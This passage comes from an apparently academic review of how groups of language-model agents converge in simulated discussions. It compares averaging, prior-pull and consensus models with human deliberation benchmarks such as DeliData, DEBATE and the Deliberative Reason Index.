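The same study offers a way to tell averaging from a pull towards the model's prior. Suppose that in each round an agent takes a share g of its opinion from the group average, a share q from the prior and the rest from its own starting opinion. Once the group has stopped moving, and if the weights don't shift the group mean, then

final mean = g × final mean + (1 − g − q) × starting mean + q × prior.

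Solving for the final mean gives

final mean = (1 − k) × starting mean + k × prior, where k = q / (1 − g).

A weak pull can have a large effect because the agents pass it on to one another. When g is 0.85, a q of only 0.12 gives a k of 0.8.

Researchers can estimate k by running the same group from many different starting opinions. If the prior is 50 and k is 0.8, a group that starts at 20 ends at 44 and a group that starts at 80 ends at 56. Under pure averaging, k is 0 and the groups stay at 20 and 80. A group that starts at 50 ends at 50 in both cases. Researchers therefore can't distinguish pure averaging from a pull toward the prior using a simulation with equal camps and a moderate prior, however many times they repeat it.

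### The re-analysis of Chuang and colleagues

Yang applied this test to an influential earlier result. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reported its reaction, which a classifier scored from −2 to 2. The groups moved towards the truth, ending at an average of −1.33 on false statements and 0.52 on true ones. Even when all ten agents began by strongly endorsing the conspiracy claim, the group ended at −1.3, which no averaging formula can produce.

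Yang tested four models on six claims. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, every model's groups ended within 1.5 points of their starting mean. On the two claims that contradict settled facts, the models' priors shifted the outcome for every model except Gemini, whose groups stayed close to their starting mean. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups ended about 46 points below where they started, and DeepSeek's ended 18 points below. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, Claude's groups dropped 28 points, GPT-5.5's 27 and DeepSeek's 6.5.

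An agent that rejects a claim outright is at 0 and can't go lower, so Yang checked whether this limit had distorted these results by testing facts with an answer in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (71%). Groups of Qwen agents moved to 71 whether they started at 15 or 90, as expected if the model has a real prior. Groups of DeepSeek and Gemini agents stayed near their starting points.

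This result weakens the case for blaming simulated agreement on the model prior. The agents averaged their opinions in disputes like the housing one, which are the kind city officials want to simulate. The prior determined the outcome mainly on questions where people would want it to.

Yang's conclusion that Chuang and colleagues conflated two mechanisms seems too strong, because all of the original topics had a true answer and Yang added the debatable claims. Chuang and colleagues also tested agents that answered repeatedly without talking, saw their opinions move the same way, and attributed the movement to the model. The re-analysis does establish that their finding doesn't extend to every topic or every model.

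### A prior on contested topics after all

Other groups of agents have shown a strong prior on questions that people do dispute. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) ran written discussions among 30 agents on climate change, vaccines and gun control, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their fullest formula predicts an agent's next opinion from a weighted combination of its current opinion, its neighbours' average opinion, its starting opinion and a fixed opinion shared by all agents. Adding the fixed opinion cut the error in predicting the group's mean opinion by up to 88%.

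The starting opinion never had a weight above 0.04, while the fixed opinion had a weight between 0.17 and 0.37. If averaging among neighbours leaves the group mean unchanged, only these two weights determine that mean in the long run. Dividing the weight of the fixed opinion by the sum of the two therefore gives Yang's k. The result is between 0.88 and 1 for every model and topic, whereas Yang's groups had a k near 0 on debatable claims. The fixed opinions ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the agents were heading for one side rather than a moderate position.

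Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, obtained a similar result with 20 Gemini 2.0 agents over 80 rounds. The agents usually agreed eventually, but DeGroot's formula correctly predicted their final stance (for, neutral or against) in only 32% of cases, about as often as guessing would. Groups tended to turn against bitcoin even when most agents had started in favour, and tended towards veganism even when most had started against it.

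The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Yang's agents in this test used newer models and gave their opinions as numbers, which may encourage arithmetic. In the other two studies, agents wrote messages, which a separate program scored. If the program rated every message as slightly favourable, the results would appear to show a prior, and Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed opinion in their model may include such measurement effects. Running the randomised-start test in both formats, with the same models and claims, would separate these explanations. Until then, I'd measure any prior on value questions in each simulation rather than treat it as a known property of language models.

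### Opinions that leave the starting range

If agents have different priors, those priors could move their opinions beyond the range they started in. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) asked three agents to diagnose a disease from the same list of symptoms and give a probability for each candidate. Over five rounds, each agent saw one neighbour's answer. In one run with a Llama model, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's first estimate.

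Their formula gives each agent a hidden anchor, an opinion that never appears in the discussion but keeps attracting the agent:

change in opinion = α × (neighbour − own) + β × (anchor − own)

An agent whose anchor equals its starting opinion behaves as in Friedkin and Johnsen's formula and stays within the range of the group's starting opinions. If the anchor lies elsewhere, the agent's opinion can move outside that range. In groups of Llama agents, an agent's probability for the correct disease went more than 0.10 beyond the starting range in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss.

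Extra parameters always improve the fit to old data, so the anchors need to be tested on new runs. For Llama, the formula with anchors explained 44% of the variation in step-by-step changes in unseen runs, against about 5% for the averaging formulas. It did no better than averaging for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu say that their positive result comes from only one model.

It can be reasonable for a group to move outside the range of its members' initial opinions. Two doctors who start from even odds and each reach 60% from independent tests should reach about 69% when they pool their results. But these agents had all read the same symptoms, so they had no separate evidence to pool. Llama's groups, which moved the most, were also the least accurate, with 43% of diagnoses correct compared with 57% for each of the others.

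### Why debate may not improve the average answer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current one. Their model represents an agent's beliefs as counts. An agent with three of its five counts on the correct answer believes that answer with probability 0.6, and it adds one count for each answer it sees. If the agents it sees hold the same belief on average, three of the next five answers should be correct, giving it six counts out of ten and leaving its belief at 0.6.

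In a single run, however, if all five answers happen to be correct, the belief rises to 0.8 and the agents become more likely to repeat that answer. They can also converge on a wrong answer in the same way. The calculation doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so it also applies to the options in a policy dispute. Agents following this rule could move towards a phased pilot in one run and towards outright opposition in the next, without a reason for either.

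In experiments on seven benchmarks, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. With a Qwen model, a majority vote before any debate was right 76.9% of the time on average, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate.

In the proof, only peers' answers change a belief, so it leaves out any prior or anchor. This seems to contradict the drift in the other studies. But the flat benchmark averages that Choi and colleagues report are weak evidence that individual groups don't drift, because upward drift on some questions could cancel out downward drift on others.

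### How a slight lean becomes a consensus

Averaging leads to the middle because opinions can take any value. When agents must choose between two options, a small lean can grow instead. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a formula that physicists use for magnets, which in simplified form is

m(t + 1) = tanh[(c × m(t) + b) / T].

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, b is the model's own lean, and T is the sampling temperature. The strength of peer influence, c, is an agent's conformity multiplied by the number of peers it sees. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

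The group's behaviour changes when c/T passes 1. With a slight lean (b/T = 0.05) and c/T at 0.5, the group settles at about 55% to 45%. With the same lean and c/T at 1.5, a group that starts evenly split ends at about 94% to 6%. In small groups the change is gradual because chance matters more.

Okawa tested this on choices with no correct answer, such as picking one of two letters or assigning tasks to Jane or John. At low temperatures, groups locked into one option within a few rounds. Low temperature also makes copies of a model choose alike even when they never interact, so the increase in agreement after the first round is better evidence of peer influence than the final agreement. Conformity alone can't explain the lock-in, because the fitted conformity of the GPT models was negative on the Jane and John task, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still locked into one option. Mixing three models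 weakened the final lean but did not remove it.

Discussions with a full scale of stances can also end with agents on one side. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents stances spread evenly around neutral on abortion, climate policy, immigration and elections. Equal averaging would bring such a group to the middle. After ten rounds, every agent that held a stance was on the same side in 53 of 108 runs. In all 21 runs that ended in complete consensus, the agents were at the far end of the scale.

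Each group run had a matching solo run, in which the same agents saw only their own earlier messages. When agents worked alone, the variance in their stances fell by 44% and they became less extreme on average. In groups, the variance fell by 70% to 86%, depending on the network, and agents became more extreme. For these three small models, repeated answering made agents more moderate, while discussion moved them toward one side.

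### Whether the network matters

In DeGroot's formula, the network of who sees whom determines how fast a group agrees and whose opinion counts most. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, argues that the network has almost no influence on the opinions language-model groups end up with. The study recorded 73,080 controlled exchanges with eight models of up to 9 billion parameters. In each exchange, an agent started with a set degree of belief in a statement, read a peer's belief, and revised its own.

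The exchanges violated three assumptions of the classical theory. Depending on the model, between 22% and 68% of updates fell outside the range between the two opinions. When the members of a pair influenced each other, their average belief also shifted, whereas averaging with equal weights would preserve it. The wording of a message changed its effect even when the number in it stayed the same.

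Small shifts in average belief add up, so a rise of 0.02 in each exchange becomes 0.6 after thirty rounds, wherever the group began. For four of the eight models, simulated groups usually ended up believing common misconceptions, whereas Chuang's agents moved towards the truth. In simulations of 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. Those simulations applied a rule fitted to the exchanges, since running the real models would have cost too much. In groups of 12 agents running the real models, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

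Okawa's formula, by contrast, predicts that fewer links weaken a consensus, and Okawa's experiments support this prediction. The two results are compatible because Okawa's formula depends on how many peers an agent hears from at once, which Dhayalkar kept at one per round in every network. Dhayalkar's networks differed in which peers an agent could hear from.

Networks also affect how fast opinions converge. In the study by Yazici and colleagues, the time disagreement took to halve closely matched the classical prediction, but the end point did not. The match may be partly due to the prompts, which told agents how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours. Yang also found that the network affected speed, but not which models converged. Claude's and GPT-5.5's groups ended about 35 points apart when each agent saw two neighbours, and within 5 points when each saw everyone. A short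 simulation on a sparse network may therefore look divided only because it stopped early.

### Where the assumptions conflict

| Formula | What changes an agent's opinion | Where a group can end |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | The opinions it sees | At one point inside the starting range |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | Those opinions and its own starting opinion | At several points inside the starting range |
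| Shared prior (Yang; Probine and colleagues) | Those, plus one opinion common to all agents | With its mean between the starting mean and the prior |
| Hidden anchors (Pokharel and Dantu) | A neighbour's opinion and the agent's own anchor | Within the range of the anchors |
| Martingale (Choi and colleagues) | A running count of peers' answers | On any answer, with no average drift across runs |
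| Biased consensus (Okawa) | Peers' choices, the model's lean and chance | Close to unanimity, if peer influence is strong |
| Measured exchanges (Dhayalkar) | One peer's opinion and wording, plus the model's drift | Wherever the drift leads |

Friedkin and Johnsen's assumption that agents stay anchored to their starting opinions has the least support. The starting opinion had almost no weight in Probine and colleagues' work, and agents that changed their opinions in Yang's written discussions held on to their latest opinion rather than their first. A persona's initial position may therefore have little lasting effect unless the prompt keeps repeating it. Even repetition may not be enough, because Probine's agents received regular reminders of their assigned stance.

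The studies also differ on whether agents ever move away from a peer. Yang paired strongly opinionated agents with a hostile neighbour and found that all five models either moved towards the neighbour or stayed put. Groups stayed split into two camps only when Yang instructed the agents to favour information that confirmed their views. Dhayalkar recorded movement away from the peer in 5% to 24% of exchanges with a clear disagreement, but that figure counts any such change from the agent's previous belief, including drift that would have happened with no peer present. When Dhayalkar counted only the out-of-range updates that ran against a model's solo drift, their share fell from 22–68% to 4–38%. Some of the apparent repulsion may likewise be the model returning to its own answer when the peer happens to be on the other side.

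## Agent groups compared with the human groups they imitate

People also move towards one another in discussion, so agents over-converge only if they agree more often, or more closely, than comparable human groups. Measuring this requires human groups whose members started from the same positions as the agents. In a replay, researchers take a recorded discussion, give each agent one participant's opening position, and compare the agents' final positions with those of the participants.

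### Drift towards the model's own view

Early work on the problem had no matched human groups. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) staged debates between agents playing Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, the agents privately rated how serious the issue was from 0 to 10. Some debates included a third agent whose only instruction was "You are an American", and its ratings served as an estimate of the model prior.

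The third agent hardly moved, while the partisan agents moved towards it. This drift looked like a Democratic win on three topics, where the third agent leaned Democratic and the Republican agents moved a long way. On illegal immigration, the third agent favoured neither party and the two sides met near the middle, so the drift looked like a compromise.

The partisans drifted in the same direction when the researchers left out the third agent. Even pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, although averaging two similar views can't make both more moderate. People may instead become more polarised. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an English study in which this happened to Labour and Conservative supporters after they discussed policy with their own side.

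Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the prior to test whether it caused the drift. They had a Republican persona answer 100 general political questions 20 times each, then fine-tuned a Mistral model on the answers with ordinary next-word prediction. The neutral agent's final rating of racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters they trained. When they reran the debates with the original personas, the partisan agents shifted too.

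That intervention is good evidence that a model's prior can steer a debate. It doesn't show how much of the original drift required debate, because Fadel and colleagues later found that agents also become less extreme when they answer repeatedly on their own. The finding has also proved less general, since the newer models Yang tested mostly averaged their opinions on disputed claims, though Probine and colleagues still found a strong prior. Replays have since added the human groups that the 2024 study lacked.

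### The card task and how Shao replayed it

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used DeliData, a public collection of 500 online group discussions of a logic puzzle called the Wason card selection task. For example, four cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. A common mistake is to turn over the 4, which fits the rule whatever letter is on its other side.

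In the 100 groups that Shao set aside for the test, 11% of people had the right answer before the discussion and 33% had it afterwards. Language models solve the puzzle far more often, so if the agents had been free to solve it, any improvement could have come from the model's skill rather than the discussion.

Shao therefore created one agent per participant and gave it that person's first answer, the four cards and the rule. The agent did not receive the correct answer or anyone else's selection. In the main version, the prompt included an instruction to defend the assigned answer and repeated that answer at every turn. Agents could write a short message or pass. The discussion ended after two rounds of agreement, when everyone passed, or after 25 messages. Each agent then gave a final selection.

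The same code scored people and agents. It counted a group as reaching full consensus when all members made the same final selection, correct or not. Shao ran each group three times in a DeepSeek model's chat mode and three times in its reasoning mode.

### Silent participants and the human consensus rate

The same code measured both groups, but the measurements were not identical because the agents always gave a final answer and the people did not. DeliData keeps each person's last recorded selection, even if that person has stopped paying attention. Suppose three members of a group settle on A and 7 through discussion, while a fourth never writes anything and still has A and 4 selected. The group is unanimous if only people who wrote a message count, but not if all four selections count.

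About a fifth of the participants never posted, and 55 of the 100 groups had at least one such member. Counting each member's last recorded selection, 24.0% of groups reached full consensus. Counting only members who had posted, 57.0% did. Based on submitted answers, the rate was 52.0% in the 98 groups with at least two submissions. In the 45 groups where every member posted, it was 51.1%.

None of these rules is clearly right. The first may treat inattention as dissent, while the second drops people who disagreed but kept quiet, such as a tenant who opposes the renovation but says nothing at a meeting about it. The agents provide almost no evidence about how to interpret silence, since only 0.2% of them stayed silent throughout.

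The choice of rule greatly affects the comparison. Over all 100 groups, chat-mode agents reached full consensus 86.0% of the time and reasoning-mode agents 96.0%, which is 62 and 72 percentage points above the lowest human figure. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, the agents' rates were 85.2% and 95.6%, and the gaps shrink to 34.1 and 44.4 points. Comparing agents with submitted human answers gives almost the same gaps, 34.0 and 43.9 points. Either of these fairer comparisons removes nearly half of the raw gap for chat mode.

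I think the smaller gaps are better to use, with some caution. Shao adopted both comparisons after seeing the results, and only the comparison across all groups was preregistered. The 45 groups were also smaller, averaging 3.2 members against 4.4 in the rest. With so few groups, the 95% interval for the chat-mode gap is wide, from 19 to 49 points, though even 19 points is a sizeable excess.

### What produced the extra agreement

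Shao then changed one part of the simulation at a time:

| Version of the replay | Chat mode: full consensus (wrong answer) | Reasoning mode: full consensus (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 86.0% (32.0%) | 96.0% (12.0%) |
| No early stopping | 87.0% (32.0%) | 100.0% (11.7%) |
| No early stopping, peers hidden | 31.0% (4.7%) | 91.0% (0%) |
| Reworded task | 80.0% (43.3%) | 98.7% (74.0%) |

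The figures in brackets are shares of all groups. Letting every discussion run to its message limit made little difference to consensus, although stopping as soon as the agents agree could inflate it by leaving them no chance to disagree again.

Hiding the other agents' messages cut chat-mode consensus from 87% to 31%, but had a very different effect in the other mode. Most of the chat-mode consensus therefore depended on agents reading one another's messages. By contrast, Jang and colleagues had found that most of the movement on policy questions did not depend on peers. Reading peers' messages also made chat-mode groups much more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

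In reasoning mode, 91% of groups agreed without exchanging messages, always on the correct cards. Those agents had evidently dropped their assigned answers and solved the puzzle separately. In the main version, where agents could read one another's messages, 17.1% of reasoning-mode agents ended with their assigned answer, compared with 34.6% in chat mode.

To remove the familiar solution, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same. Reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but the share agreeing on the correct answer fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, and 74% now agreed on a wrong one. The ordinary meanings of the words may have misled the agents, and the reworded rule is less natural. Shao did not hide peers on this version, so it isn't clear whether the agents each made the same mistake or persuaded one another.

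Groups running on Qwen3-14B, from a second model family, reached full consensus 65.7% of the time. Shao compares this with a human rate of 24.0%, but using the human rate based on submitted answers, 52.0%, would reduce the excess to about 14 points. Qwen groups also improved their accuracy about as often as human groups did (37.7% against 41.0%), whereas reasoning-mode DeepSeek groups improved in 85.3% of cases. How much agent groups over-converge probably depends heavily on the model.

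Instructing agents to defend their assigned answer helped a little, lowering consensus from 98.7% to 81.7% in chat mode and from 100% to 96.0% in reasoning mode. Repeating the assigned answer at every turn did not lower consensus further, and in chat mode it went back up to 86.0%.

### A classroom discussion where agents converged too little

The card task has a right answer, which can lead agents to agree. In a supplementary study, Shao used the same method on a discussion with no right answer. Twenty students at a Japanese university, eight of whom had experience of job hunting, split into five groups to discuss the ethics of using AI in hiring. Each student rated five statements before reading about the subject, after reading, and after the discussion.

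Shao measured the distance between the average ratings of the experienced and inexperienced students. It fell 77%, from 2.59 before the reading to 0.60 after the discussion. The agents started from the ratings the students gave after the reading. In the two versions without repeated reminders, the distance was still about 1.91 at the end. The gap therefore closed only about a third as much in the simulation as it did among the students, or about a quarter as much counting only the change after the reading.

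This is weak evidence against any general claim that agents agree too readily. There were only five groups, and Shao ran each version once. The study also measured the gap between two kinds of student, not whether the members of a group agreed. To protect the students' privacy, Shao processed their text with a model on a local machine, so the model may have changed along with the task. Reminding agents of their opening opinions at every turn even brought them closer together here, with a drop of 1.28 compared with about 0.69 in the other versions, but with one run per version that could easily be chance.

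### The DEBATE benchmark

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger comparison on contested questions. It contains recorded discussions among 2,788 people in the United States, who met online in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 statements on which Americans are divided. Some were about values, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", and others were factual, such as a claim about the federal deficit. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues have also used these discussions to test the Belief Engine.

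Each participant first gave a private opinion, from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), and explained it. Participants then talked in pairs for three rounds, meeting each of the other three group members once. In each round, both partners wrote a short public post and then chatted for four minutes. After the last round, everyone gave a private opinion again. The researchers kept only groups in which all four members finished and wrote something relevant at each stage. This avoids the scoring problem in DeliData but leaves out people who would have stayed silent in a less structured meeting.

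For each person, the researchers created an agent with that person's demographic details, first private opinion and explanation, and first post. They ran the agents in two modes. In next-message prediction, the agent reads the messages people wrote and writes the next one. In full-dynamics simulation, the agents read their own earlier messages and one another's, so mistakes can build up. Errors were larger in the second mode, which is closer to how an official would use a simulation.

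Chuang and colleagues measured convergence by the change in the standard deviation (SD) of the four opinions:

ΔSD = SD at the end − SD at the start.

A group whose opinions start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 has a standard deviation (SD) of 2.06. If the opinions end at 2, 2, 5 and 5, the SD is 1.50 and the change in SD (ΔSD) is −0.56. A more negative ΔSD means more convergence. Another measure was how far each agent's opinions, and its changes of opinion, were from those of the person it represented.

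People converged very little. In the groups held back for testing, their average ΔSD was −0.08 for public posts and −0.10 for private opinions, compared with −0.18 and −0.34 for agents running on Llama-3.1-8B in full-dynamics simulation. People who began at either end of the scale tended to stay there, while the Llama agents often moved to the categories in between.

A language model had assigned the stances in the written posts, so the researchers checked 20 groups by hand. The gap between people and agents remained, with a ΔSD of −0.11 for people and −0.33 for agents on final opinions. Changing the sampling temperature did not remove it either. When GPT-4o-mini agents lost access to their first opinion and first post, their private ΔSD fell from −0.32 to −0.59. The starting opinion therefore limits how much agents converge, even though Shao found no benefit in repeating it at every turn.

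Part of the excess convergence may come from how agents respond to a partner. People moved somewhat towards the first person they talked to, and the Llama agents did so more consistently. Averaging also makes opinions converge too much. When Chuang and colleagues fitted DeGroot's averaging formula to the human data, it gave about 86% of the weight to a person's own public stance but still produced a public ΔSD of −0.37.

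### How far fine-tuning reduced the excess

The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on the human discussions, in which people mostly kept their opinions. The models learned to predict what each participant wrote next from what that person had seen. This training minimised log loss, as pre-training does, and it reduced over-convergence, which is further evidence against the idea that next-token prediction itself causes the problem.

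The table gives the average private ΔSD in full-dynamics simulation before and after fine-tuning. The first column covers new groups discussing statements that appeared in training, and the second covers statements that did not.

| | New groups | New statements |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.34 → −0.06 | −0.47 → −0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −0.58 → −0.08 | −0.67 → −0.30 |
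| Mistral-7B | −0.48 → −0.22 | −0.62 → −0.20 |

With familiar statements, Llama and Qwen agents ended up converging slightly less than people. With new ones, all three models still converged more than people, and Qwen converged almost four times as much. Public posts showed the same pattern, except that the original Llama model converged no more than people on new statements (a public ΔSD of −0.10 against −0.11), so there was no excess convergence for fine-tuning to remove.

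A simulation can match the human average and still have large errors for individual groups. After fine-tuning, the Llama simulation still missed the private ΔSD of a typical new group by 0.56, several times the average human change. The reported gains may be slightly overstated because the researchers used test data to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

One participant's replay illustrates the improvement. This person strongly disagreed that news organisations report well on government leaders, and described the organisations as biased and owned by billionaires. The original Llama agent began to praise transparency and independent fact-checkers and finished at 6, in complete agreement with the statement. It had moved from one end of the scale to the other rather than becoming too moderate. The fine-tuned agent finished at 1, as the person had.

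### Replays and value disputes

On the card task, Shao could separate agreement on the right answer from agreement on a wrong one. Nobody can do that for euthanasia or the renovation plan, so the human group is the only standard. A replay can show that agents agree more than people did, but not that the people's level of agreement was right. Participants may keep an opinion because they weighed the alternatives or because they were bored, and a model trained to match them will copy their persistence in either case.

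The stance measures also leave out reasons. If the person behind the union agent opposes the renovation because of rents and the agent opposes it because of noise, the agent still gets a perfect score. Chuang and colleagues collected written explanations, which could reveal such mismatches, and compared the wording of the agents' final explanations with that of the people's. Fine-tuning raised the overlap only from 0.09 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people can give the same reason in different words, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the reasons differed, but the improvement in stances doesn't show that the reasons improved as much.

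City officials would rarely have a recording in which the people they want to simulate discuss the plan they want to test. The results for new statements are therefore more relevant to them, but they are also weaker. The participants in DEBATE were also anonymous strangers who talked for less than half an hour, did not have to reach a decision together, and did not have their homes at stake. Comparisons with citizens' assemblies come closer to a real decision.

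An official also could not correct for over-convergence by adding a fixed amount of disagreement to the result, because a correction based on DEBATE would have made the classroom simulation worse. Agents converged more than people did in DEBATE, where people's views barely moved, but less than people did in the classroom, where people's views moved a long way. Agents' convergence may vary less between settings than people's does, but two studies with different measures are weak evidence for that.

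## Tests borrowed from citizens' assemblies

Replays compare the final positions of agents and people but not their reasons. Political scientists who study citizens' assemblies have a survey that covers both positions and reasons, which Flechtner's agents filled in before and after their discussions. Researchers use it to check whether people who differ in how they rate considerations differ by a similar amount in how they rank policies.

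### Good talk without joint reasoning

A more common way to judge a deliberation is to score what the participants say. The Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed for parliamentary debates, gives credit for justifying positions, showing respect, making constructive proposals and engaging with opponents. AQuA automates this scoring with models trained on human coders' judgements.

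Agents can do well on such measures without reasoning together. Suppose the owners' agent thanks the tenants' union for raising displacement, gives figures on construction costs and offers to keep talking. The message is polite and well justified, but it doesn't address the right to return. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues object in *How Deliberation Happens* (2023) that discourse scores mostly describe individual speakers, so adding them up doesn't show whether the group weighed all the relevant considerations. They also reject opinion change as a measure, because group polarisation can change people's minds without deliberation.

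Jang and colleagues simulated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, using agents built from the participants' survey records, and compared each stage with the real panel. They concluded that visible deliberation, a match with the population's opinions, and changes of stance caused by peers are separate properties, so a simulation can have one without the others.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from an event with 617 people in 116 groups. The support people expressed in their statements predicted how their group's opinion shifted, and the link was stronger when they justified their statements well. Novel arguments did not strengthen it. But language models write justifications so readily that a well-justified message is weaker evidence of reasoning when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person.

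### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index

In *Intersubjective Reasoning and the Formation of Metaconsensus*, Niemeyer treats meta-consensus as something that authentic deliberation should produce. When people share an understanding of how considerations lead to preferences, their disagreement over preferences should be proportional to their disagreement over considerations. For example, the more two people disagree about the risks of nuclear power, the more they should disagree about whether to build it.

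The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) turns this idea into a number. Participants rate about 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate and rank a handful of policies. For an Australian citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest, the statements included "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism", and the five policies ranged from closing the road to paving it.

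For each pair of participants, researchers then calculate two Spearman correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their policy rankings. A Spearman correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Flechtner gives the index as

DRI = 1 − (2/n) Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|

Here C_i and P_i are participant i's ratings and ranking, ρ is the Spearman correlation, and the sum runs over all n pairs in the group. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations.

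Suppose the union's agent and the owners' agent are the only pair. If their ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.2 and their policy rankings at 0.9, the gap is 0.7 and the DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4. They rank the phased pilot and its alternatives almost identically but share few reasons for doing so.

If the correlations are −0.5 and −0.4 instead, the gap is 0.1 and the DRI is 0.8. The two agents now disagree about policy about as much as they disagree about the considerations. Both sides can understand this kind of disagreement. A vote count would still make the first pair look more successful.

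Flechtner says the index lies between −1 and 1, but the formula can give lower values, since a pair with correlations of −1 and 1 scores −3. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides both the original formula and an adjusted version. Niemeyer and colleagues add that scores are strictly comparable only when they come from the same survey, so changes within a group are more informative than differences between topics.

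Before deliberation, the 12 members of the Daintree jury agreed a good deal on the considerations but much less on the options, which is the reverse of simulated agreement. Their Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims by campaigners on both sides. After deliberation, the DRI was 0.49 because the members' preferences had come to match the considerations they already shared.

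The DRI rose in 16 of 19 forums, and the estimated effect of taking part was 0.113. A study in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group that only filled in the surveys. The DRI improved in both deliberating groups but not in the control group. This is fairly good evidence that, in people, the index responds to deliberation and not just to taking the survey a second time.

### Twelve assembly topics and 1,980 simulated discussions

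Flechtner used surveys from real citizens' assemblies on twelve topics, including climate policy, healthcare, bioethics and urban planning. Of the eleven model configurations tested, nine used a single model from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek or Kimi families, some with extended reasoning, and two were mixed-model groups.

The experiment ran each configuration on each topic under three prompting regimes. In the first, the five agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, which measures how much their answers change without deliberation. In the second, they were told only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. In the third, normative regime, they were also instructed to be respectful, give reasons, engage with others' arguments and seek a shared understanding, but not to average their positions. With five runs of each combination, the total was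 1,980 runs.

| Measure | Agents, normative prompt | Agents, basic prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.939 (both prompts) | 2.939 (both prompts) | 2.980 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | Smaller, not reliably above zero | 0.099 |
| Spread of answers before discussion | 6.51 | 6.56 | 18.78 |
| Spread of answers after discussion | 6.77 | 6.93 | 17.57 |

The agents' talk was close to human quality. The human score comes from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, rather than the twelve assemblies, so the human talk and survey answers come from different people. Flechtner also reports that the agents' scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 against 0.43. Averaging could explain some of this difference. If each agent score averages the ten messages of a session while each human score covers a single contribution, averaging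 alone could reduce 0.43 to about 0.14.

The agents' gain in DRI was under a third of the human gain, but both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval is −0.004 to 0.076 for the normative prompt and 0.026 to 0.196 for people, so the two overlap. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduces the benchmark's software, DelibSim, calls the agents' improvement small but reliable (p = 0.005). Flechtner gives p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents' interval can include zero despite these p-values because it allows for the choice of topics, while the test compares prompts within the twelve topics used. The agents probably improved a little on these topics, but the study can't establish that they would on others.

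The two gains also have different baselines. The agents' gain is measured against groups that took the survey twice without talking, while the human gain is the whole change from before to after the assembly. If people become somewhat more consistent just by answering again, the true gap between the gains is smaller, although the Uppsala control group suggests that they don't.

The change varied widely between topics. The biggest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do with a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the change was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner interprets this to mean that discussion helps agents when the link between considerations and policies is fairly clear, and fails when that link is what people are arguing about. Twelve topics are too few to establish such a pattern, and no single topic's effect remained statistically significant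 after correction for multiple comparisons. Niemeyer and colleagues found that complexity also held back human groups unless the organisers began with activities in which participants worked out their own principles for the discussion.

Flechtner found little real disagreement in the transcripts. Agents acknowledged one another, listed balanced considerations and built elaborate policy frameworks together, but rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing separate parts of the same view.

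### Why the agents' answers spread out

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict the finding that agents over-converge on their final answers. During discussion, people's survey answers drew together by about 6%, while the agents' answers spread out by 4% to 6%.

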